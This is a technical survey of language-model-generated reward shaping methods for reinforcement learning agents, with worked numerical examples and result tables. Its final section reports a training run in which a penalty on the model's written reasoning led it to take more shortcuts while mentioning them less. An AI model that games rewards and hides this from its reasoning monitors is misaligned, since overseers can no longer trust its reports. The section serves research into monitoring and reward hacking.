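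The list is the same in every run, so a designer can put it in the first prompt and skip the probe. Wang and colleagues tested this with three models. The first draft and the revision now had the same full interface description and warnings, and the revision also had the probe results and the diagnosis.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft → revised | KeyCorridor, first draft → revised |
|---|---|---|
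| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

The better prompt alone raised Haiku's first drafts by about 21 points on each task. Revision raised the average in five of six cases and lowered it in one, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Ten seeds are too few to rule out a useful gain, since success rates on KeyCorridor often varied by 40 points between seeds. But the experiment does not confirm that diagnosing a reward works better than writing it with good instructions in the first place.

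The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks lucky. Wang and colleagues reran the standard procedure on that task in five smaller experiments of three to five seeds, and success averaged between 35% and 71%. In one of these experiments, switching off the rule that detects unearned bonuses raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the rule had been wrongly flagging good rewards.

A further experiment helps explain why almost any method that gives the model more than one attempt improves on one-shot code. Wang and colleagues trained agents on DoorKey-8×8 with every combination of five generated rewards and five training seeds. They estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). The model writes some good rewards and some useless ones, and the main thing is to avoid the useless ones. Writing three drafts and keeping the one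 with the best probe results gave 92.3% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. A small evolutionary search averaged higher than the diagnostic method on both tasks with the same number of model calls and episodes, but again the differences were not significant.

### Code that measures progress

Nothing in Wang and colleagues' procedure makes the generated rewards potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy. One way to avoid this is to have the model write a potential. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to split a robot task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". In the same response, the model writes two functions. One works out from the robot's state which subtask it is on. The other, Φ(s), measures progress through the whole task. The agent receives

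γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ completes the task

and the name of the current subtask as an extra input.

The experiments used simulated robot arms in two collections of tasks, Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five seeds per task. In two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, agents with the progress potential succeeded almost every time, while agents with the other methods, including a Text2Reward function, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

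An ablation kept the same code for Φ, the model's measure of progress, and changed only the form of the reward. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the agent with Φ(s) itself instead of the change in Φ, its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. This would be expected if the agent learned to keep the task nearly finished, since it then receives a high reward on every step.

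The paper's theory has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues present Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values as a proof of efficient convergence, but the equivalence holds for any potential, including a terrible one, so it cannot prove that their potential speeds up learning. Their proof of policy invariance also does not discuss the potential at the end of an episode. The evidence that the method learns faster comes from the experiments.

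### Asking for a score or a comparison

A progress function in code needs access to the robot's exact state. In the second approach, a model judges the state directly from a description or picture. In the simplest version, the model outputs a number. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* uses a language model to split a task into subgoals and rate, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. The rating serves as the potential, and the paper argues that even absurd ratings leave the optimal policy unchanged.

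That argument has a gap when the subgoal changes. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), where g is the current subgoal. When the agent picks up the key, s′ scores 1 for "get the key", but the subgoal then changes to "open the door", for which s′ scores 0. The next step therefore subtracts 0 instead of 1, and the agent keeps a bonus of γ for finishing the subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′), would repair the formula. In the paper's numerical check, the optimal policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times the size of the native reward, but the three-state task had no subgoals.

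The paper has no evidence on learning speed either, because the researchers turned shaping off in their only training experiment. They did so because scoring takes about two model calls per agent step, and training would have taken weeks on the available processors.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, need far fewer calls. Their model compares pairs of images, and a small network learns a score from the comparisons:

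1. The agent explores, and the program stores camera images of what happened.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, receives each pair with a short goal such as "Open a drawer" and decides which image is closer to achieving it, or that there is no difference.
3. A network learns to give each image a score r that fits these answers. If two images have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the model prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).
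4. The potential is Φ = 0.9 × σ(r), where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Terminal states have a potential of zero.
5. The program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience with the new potential, and training continues.

If one image has a score of 0 and another a score of 2, the network predicts that the model will prefer the second 88% of the time. Their potentials are 0.45 and 0.79, and with γ at 0.99 the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.33 for moving from the first state to the second. The factor of 0.9 keeps every potential below the native reward of 1, so the agent always has an incentive to reach the goal.

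A run of a million steps needs about 5,000 comparisons. Müller and Kudenko used open models with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They ran each method five times on each of four Meta-World tasks and three tasks in a simulated kitchen. The most informative baseline, RL-VLM-F, learns a score from the same kind of comparisons but adds it directly to the native reward.

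As a check on its answers, the model compared 100 images from each task in every possible pairing. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct answers | Score used as a potential | Score used as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Better than no shaping | Similar to the potential |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Better than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
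| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Better than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Press button | 59.4% | Better than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | Better than no shaping | Similar to the potential |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better than no shaping | Worse than no shaping |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than no shaping | Worse than no shaping |

The model's answers were surprisingly poor. In the Meta-World tasks, it chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the order. Because the program draws pairs at random, this bias mostly cancels out and leaves a weak signal. That signal was enough to help on the window task, even though the model chose the second image in 94% of comparisons there. On the button task, the learned potential even outperformed a hand-designed reward with access to the exact positions of the objects. That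 reward was not potential-based, and agents trained on it could settle on a worse policy.

Accuracy does not predict when the direct reward fails. The answers for the burner were the second most accurate, yet the direct reward interfered with learning there.

### Milestones and the World Potential Model

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that act by typing commands, rather than to the arms and grids of the earlier tasks. The agents work in two text environments, doing household chores such as cleaning a cup in ALFWorld and school science experiments in ScienceWorld. The native reward is 10 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. The baseline is GRPO, a training method that runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. GRPO usually gives every action in an attempt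 the same credit, so a good first move in a failed attempt is treated as a mistake.

The World Potential Model is an off-the-shelf model used to judge how much of a task the agent has already done. It does not predict whether the agent will succeed from there, so its output is not an estimate of V*. Zhao and colleagues first tested whether seven open models could identify which of two partly completed attempts had made more progress. The models were right 92.5% of the time on average, far more often than in the image comparisons. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the text includes explicit statements of what the agent has picked up or opened, and the ALFWorld test left out pairs that were nearly tied.

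To turn such judgements into numbers, a model reads the task and one successful expert attempt and writes a ladder of milestones. For a task with a cup, the ladder starts like this:

| Milestone | Φ |
|---|---|
| Not started | 0 |
| The cup is in view | 0.10 |
| The agent holds the cup | 0.25 |
| The agent is at the sink with the cup | 0.40 |

During training, a fixed model with 32 billion parameters reads what the agent has done and picks the milestone that best matches the agent's progress. Its input never includes the expert's attempt. In a separate test against labels from the environments, it picked the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

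The agent receives the familiar γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) after each action, but the method does not preserve the optimal policy, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. It breaks both of the conditions that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates, a matching discount and a final potential of zero. Its shaping reward uses γ = 0.99, while the total uses a smaller discount,

β = γρ = 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405

and an attempt that fails keeps its last potential.

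The mismatch is deliberate. With ρ below 1, the potentials along the way no longer cancel, and the state k steps ahead still adds

γ(1 − ρ)β^(k−1) Φ

to the total, so the agent does better if it makes progress early and does not undo it. That sounds harmless, but it can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy reaches a milestone worth 0.8 with its first action and then does nothing until the limit of 30 actions. Its total is 0.69. Another makes no visible progress but succeeds with its last action in three attempts out of ten. Its average total is 0.56, although only the second policy ever completes the task. With a proper potential, the first would be worth nothing and the second about 2.2.

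Nothing that drastic appears in the results. The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over three seeds.

| Agent | ALFWorld, GRPO → with potentials | ScienceWorld, GRPO → with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% → 60.5% | 51.6% → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% → 72.1% | 66.4% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% → 53.6% | 43.0% → 46.1% |

Success rose in all six cases, by 5.1 points on average, but the cause is harder to identify. Unlike the baseline, the new method gives each action its own credit, discounts late success more heavily and benefits from an expert's solution to each training task. Zhao and colleagues did not run the method with milestones assigned at random, which would have shown how much the model's judgement matters, or with ρ = 1 and a final potential of zero, which would have shown whether giving up policy invariance gained anything. They also chose ρ = 0.95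 without trying other values.

### Cost and the effect of wrong judgements

The methods differ greatly in how often they call the model and in what else they need.

| Method | Model calls | Other requirements | Optimal policy preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reward code | Up to 4, all before full training | Named facts, such as what the agent carries | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, progress code | 1, before training | A description of the state variables | Yes, if the final potential is zero |
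| Müller and Kudenko, image comparisons | About 5,000 per million steps | Camera images and a one-sentence goal | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, milestones | Up to about 3,800 per update of the agent | An expert solution to each training task | No |

Having the model write the reward as code is by far the cheapest approach. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 model calls in their three-model comparison cost $9.49 in total. The probe runs add training time, but the finished program takes almost no compute to run. A person can also read a short program and easily spot a reward of 0.02 per forward step, whereas a network trained on thousands of comparisons has no such line to inspect.

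A mistake in reward code does more harm, however, because the agent keeps collecting the faulty reward and gets better at collecting it with more training. The probe run is meant to catch this, but the diagnosis can also be wrong. When Wang and colleagues tried their method on simulated running and hopping, the tasks had no yes-or-no measure of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The rules therefore classified every high reward as a sign of cheating, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of its code. On the hopping task, agents with the revised rewards scored 525, compared with 882 for agents with the default reward and the same number of episodes. A new set of rules stopped the false alarms but did not produce a reliable gain.

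When shaping rewards come from a potential, wrong judgements should only slow learning. Müller and Kudenko tested this on the door task by replacing the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. They ran each setting 20 times. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, and from about 60% accuracy they learned faster than with random answers. When most answers were wrong, agents at first did worse than with no shaping, because the potential drew them away from the door. They still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong.

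More surprisingly, the agents with wrong answers eventually overtook those with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential made the misinformed agents explore more, even if in the wrong direction. This may be because any positive potential subtracts (1 − γ)Φ from the reward on each step where nothing changes, which discourages the agent from staying put. Whatever the cause, part of the benefit in this task did not come from knowing what an open door looks like. The small gains on the door and drawer tasks, where the real model's answers were no better than chance, may have the same source.

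## Explanations as training signals for language models

A language model trained to write answers receives a reward as sparse as the one in the locked-door task. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the only score comes after the last token. That score often comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much they would like a new one. Token-level credit is the part of the score that training assigns to each token. When the last token gets all the credit, training still has to determine which of several hundred earlier tokens contributed to the score.

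### Dividing one score among the tokens

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward model's score among the tokens with SHAP and LIME, two standard tools for explaining a network's predictions. Both mask some of the tokens, record how the score changes, and estimate how much each token contributed. LIME fits a linear formula to the masked scores. SHAP averages what a token adds to every combination of the others.

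Their worked example is the answer "I like apples", with a score of 2.1.

| Visible tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| All three | 2.1 |

The token "I" adds 0.3 on its own, 0.4 to "like", 0.1 to "apples" and 0.4 to the other two together. SHAP gives the first and last of these a weight of 1/3 and the middle two a weight of 1/6:

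0.3/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.1/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.32

The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Apart from rounding, the three contributions add up to 2.1.

Before the model receives any reward, a softmax function turns these amounts into positive shares that sum to 1, here 21%, 29% and 50%. The program then divides part of the score among the tokens in those proportions and leaves the rest on the last token. If it divides 80% of the score, "I" gets 0.36, "like" gets 0.48 and "apples" gets 1.26.

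Koo and colleagues choose the weights for SHAP, LIME and the undivided score with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. In each of 25 trials, they train the language model briefly with one set of weights and measure the average reward on held-out prompts. They then use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next set. Hu and colleagues used the same two-level arrangement to learn how far to trust advice, but their upper level followed derivatives instead of searching by trial.

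They also argue that additive attributions leave the optimal policy unchanged. If the potential of a partial answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions, each new token raises the potential by its own contribution. Its reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which the invariance theorem covers when γ is 1. However, the proof treats the contributions as adding up only approximately to the score. A more serious problem is that the potential does not depend on the state alone. SHAP computes the contributions from the finished answer, so "I like" has a potential of 0.93 if the next word is "apples" and probably a different one if it is "rain", even though the model was in the same state in both cases when it wrote "like".

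The conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. Without discounting, an answer's return is the sum of its token rewards, and the shares always sum to 1. "I like apples" therefore gets a total reward of 2.1 however the program divides it, so the ranking of complete answers cannot change. Random shares would preserve the ranking too, so, as with absurd potentials, the guarantee is no evidence that the credit goes to the right words.

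The softmax step can assign the reward to the wrong tokens. Suppose an answer scores −2, with contributions of 1 from one token and −3 from another. Softmax gives the first token 98% of the score and the second 2%, so the helpful token receives nearly all of the penalty. Average scores in the experiments were between 4 and 7, so this was probably uncommon.

Koo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar set, UltraFeedback. The win rates, adjusted for answer length, measure how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred a model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers before.

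| Division of the score | HH-RLHF, score and win rate | UltraFeedback, score and win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 5.94, 48.7% | 4.35, 57.6% |
| SHAP with fixed weights | 5.91, 54.0% | 4.46, 53.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, searched weights | 6.58, 56.3% | 4.51, 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched weights | 5.74, 51.0% | 4.44, 59.6% |

The best mix beat the undivided score on every measure. Adding a third source, the reward model's attention pattern, made the results worse, although a successful search could have given that source a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were too few for the larger search. The figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

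The method also requires a lot of computation. An exact SHAP calculation for k tokens needs 2ᵏ evaluations of the reward model. The shortcut that Koo and colleagues use needs up to k², which is still 40,000 for a 200-token answer. The explanation also covers only the reward model's behaviour. If the reward model gives higher scores to long words for no good reason, SHAP will credit those words, and the language model will learn to use them more quickly.

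### Where written criticism enters training

A critic's explanation can include information that the score lacks, for example that the third line of a calculation divides by 4 when it should divide by 2. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the critic's wording they keep. Some train on the whole critique, while others reduce the judgement to a score for each step or one for the whole answer. Two methods from early 2026 keep the wording and leave the reward unchanged.

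*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a model answers a prompt, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again with its first answer and the critique added to the prompt. Rewarding both attempts mainly improves the second, because the model gets better at using criticism. But users want a good first answer and supply no critique, so Song and colleagues developed two ways to carry the improvement over to the first answer.

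The first, self-distillation, trains the model to give the corrected answer y₁ in reply to the original prompt x₀, with no critique in sight. The update follows

[R(y₁) − b] ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where R is the reward, π is the model's probability of writing the answer, ∇ log π is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The usual choice for b would be the average of the second attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four are right after criticism. The usual choice leaves 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from four good corrections. With the average of the first attempts, each correction counts for 0.75.

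The formula omits a factor that would correct for the model having written y₁ in reply to a different prompt. With that factor, the update would on average point in the right direction for improving first answers. Song and colleagues found the corrected update too noisy in practice, so they accepted some bias in return for stability.

Their second method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer as an additional task, much as Lampinen and colleagues' game agents predicted explanations. The model can then criticise its own drafts when no judge is available. Both methods beat standard training, which uses only scores, on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

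*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, which uses critiques to help a model learn from prompts on which it always fails. GOLF builds on GRPO, in which the model learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all score zero, because none beats the average. GOLF puts the failed answers and their critiques into one long prompt and asks the same model for new answers. If any of these succeeds, it replaces one of the failures. The group's average score is then 1/8, so the successful answer counts for +0.875 and each remaining failure for −0.125. GOLF treats the new answer as a reply to the original prompt during training, and separately rewards the model for refining answers well.

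These methods add no F to the reward, so they are not reward shaping and the invariance theorem does not apply to them. Instead, they use written feedback to change which answers the model learns from or to give it something extra to predict. A wrong critique does limited harm in self-distillation and GOLF, because both still score the corrected answer with the reward. The prediction task has no such check, so a model trained on it would learn to reproduce the critic's mistakes. Tayal and colleagues note that there is still no theory of when written feedback reduces the experience a model needs.

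Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on open-ended chat and writing. A large Qwen model was the judge and critic during training, and GPT-4o was the final judge. The table shows the average of six measures.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Comparison-based reward only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| The same kind of reward, with critiques (Critique-GRPO) | 40.9 | 67.0 |
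| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that refines answers using critiques alone, gained one point over the plain reward with Llama and nothing with Qwen. GOLF's advantage must therefore come largely from what it adds, such as showing the model several failures at once and training it to refine them. Almost half of GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO with Llama comes from the length-adjusted win rate on a single benchmark.

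Huang and colleagues also report that GOLF is about 2.2 times more sample-efficient than the baseline. On three benchmarks, it matched the baseline's final score in 2.25, 2.3 and 2.1 times fewer training steps. But each GOLF step generates a second group of answers for refinement. If the baseline generated only one group per step, GOLF needed about 10% fewer answers to reach the same score, not counting the critiques it also uses.

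### Subgoals for web agents

When a language model operates a website, its intermediate states are easier to judge than the tokens of an essay. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that web agents most often failed by getting stuck midway, typically repeating the same few actions. Their training method, MiRA, adds a reward for progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, splits each task into subgoals and checks which ones an attempt completed.

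From successful attempts, a program then computes progress labels. Suppose a task has three subgoals, the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, and the attempt ends at step 9. Progress is 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, with straight lines in between, so it is 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7. A network P learns to predict these labels from the current page and the actions so far. The agent receives

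r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and α sets the strength of the shaping. The subgoals are informative but fallible. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% had really completed the task, and about 40% of successful attempts had missed at least one subgoal.

The paper describes this as a practical relative of potential-based shaping without the strict guarantee, but later claims that the progress reward does not bias the optimal policy. The earlier description is accurate, because the formula leaves out γ and an attempt that stops two-thirds of the way keeps a reward of about 0.67α, which a terminal potential of zero would have cancelled.

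The later assertion relies on MiRA's main critic, which estimates the chance of success V and learns only from the final outcome. Because that critic never learns the shaped values, however, its estimates cannot cancel the potentials in the reward as a PPO critic's can. In MiRA, one part of the training signal is

r + α[P(s′) − P(s)] + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose one click leads to a page with a 60% chance of success and raises progress by 0.1, while another leads to a page with a 50% chance and raises progress by 0.4. With α at 0.5 and no discounting, the terms that differ between the clicks add up to 0.65 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Training on this part of the signal favours the worse click even if V is perfectly accurate. The other part uses the rewards of the whole attempt, which reduces this bias.

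The open model Gemma 3 12B still improved on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then WebRL (reward for final success only) | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

Imitation training accounts for two-thirds of the paper's headline rise from 6.4% to 43.0%. WebRL is a fairer comparison because it started from the same imitation-trained model. MiRA beat it by 7.9 points, or about 13 tasks, but MiRA also had a much stronger model checking its subgoals.

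### Proof steps that a program can check

In formal mathematics, a program can replace the model that judges each step. Lean checks proofs written in a precise language, and each step, called a tactic, either passes or produces an error. Lean's rules specify when a tactic applies and what remains to be proved afterwards, so they resemble the domain theories of explanation-based learning more closely than a language model's judgement does. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these checks to reward individual tactics.

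The model writes four proofs for each theorem. Every tactic in a proof that passes scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1, because later steps build on an invalid one. The program lowers each score by the fraction of the four proofs that passed, then adds the result to the training signal at the tactic's first token, which names the kind of step. If one proof in four passes, its tactics get 0.75. In the other three, tactics before the error get −0.30 and the rest get −0.35. The model also receives GRPO's usual credit for the proof as a whole.

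With these numbers, a valid step in a failed proof gets almost the same penalty as an invalid one. The difference is 0.05, while the difference between valid steps in successful and failed proofs is 1.05. Most of the added signal therefore repeats whether the whole proof succeeded and concentrates that information on the tokens where the model chooses a tactic.

Kim and Yun tested this mainly on STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts on two sets, MiniF2F and ProofNet.

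| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

Tactic scores improved results over the whole-proof reward by 1.3 points on MiniF2F, where results typically varied by about half a point between runs, but gave no improvement on ProofNet. The last row shows results without any information about where the error occurred. Performance on MiniF2F hardly changed, so locating the error contributes little to the gain there, although the drop on ProofNet suggests that the location may matter for some problems. With a second prover, the gains over the whole-proof reward were 0.4 and 0.9 points. The method adds almost no computation because Lean has to check the proofs anyway.

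Kim and Yun relate their scores to an ideal potential, the probability that the model will successfully complete a partial proof. This probability would rise along a valid proof and fall to zero at the first error. Their fixed scores only roughly imitate those changes, and they say they offer no formal guarantee. They show that the scores along any single proof equal the changes in some potential, but this is true of any sequence of rewards, including the circling bicycle's. The theorem requires one potential that holds for every attempt, but here the same opening tactic scores 1 in a proof that later passes and −0.05 in one that later fails.

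The simpler argument that justified using SHAP does not apply here either, because the tactic scores do not sum to a fixed total. A successful proof with ten tactics would score 10 and one with two would score 2, so maximising the sum would favour padding proofs with unnecessary tactics. Training avoids this because it never sums the tactic scores over a proof, and average proof length stayed stable.

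Lean's feedback also doesn't show whether a valid step is useful. In one failed proof of a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, then called a linear arithmetic tactic that could not handle the problem's unknown function. Lean accepted the substitutions, so only the last call received the larger penalty. Goal regression would have left out the substitutions because it starts from what the goal requires.

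### A penalty on the model's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward meant for the answer can affect that text instead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

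Suppose, for illustration, that honest work succeeds 60% of the time, a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time, success gives a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. The expected reward is then 0.6 for honest work and 0.4 for a shortcut the model mentions, as the designers would want. But the expected reward for a shortcut the model doesn't mention is 0.9, so the optimal policy is to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

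Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during training, so the drop in mentions did not reflect better behaviour. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
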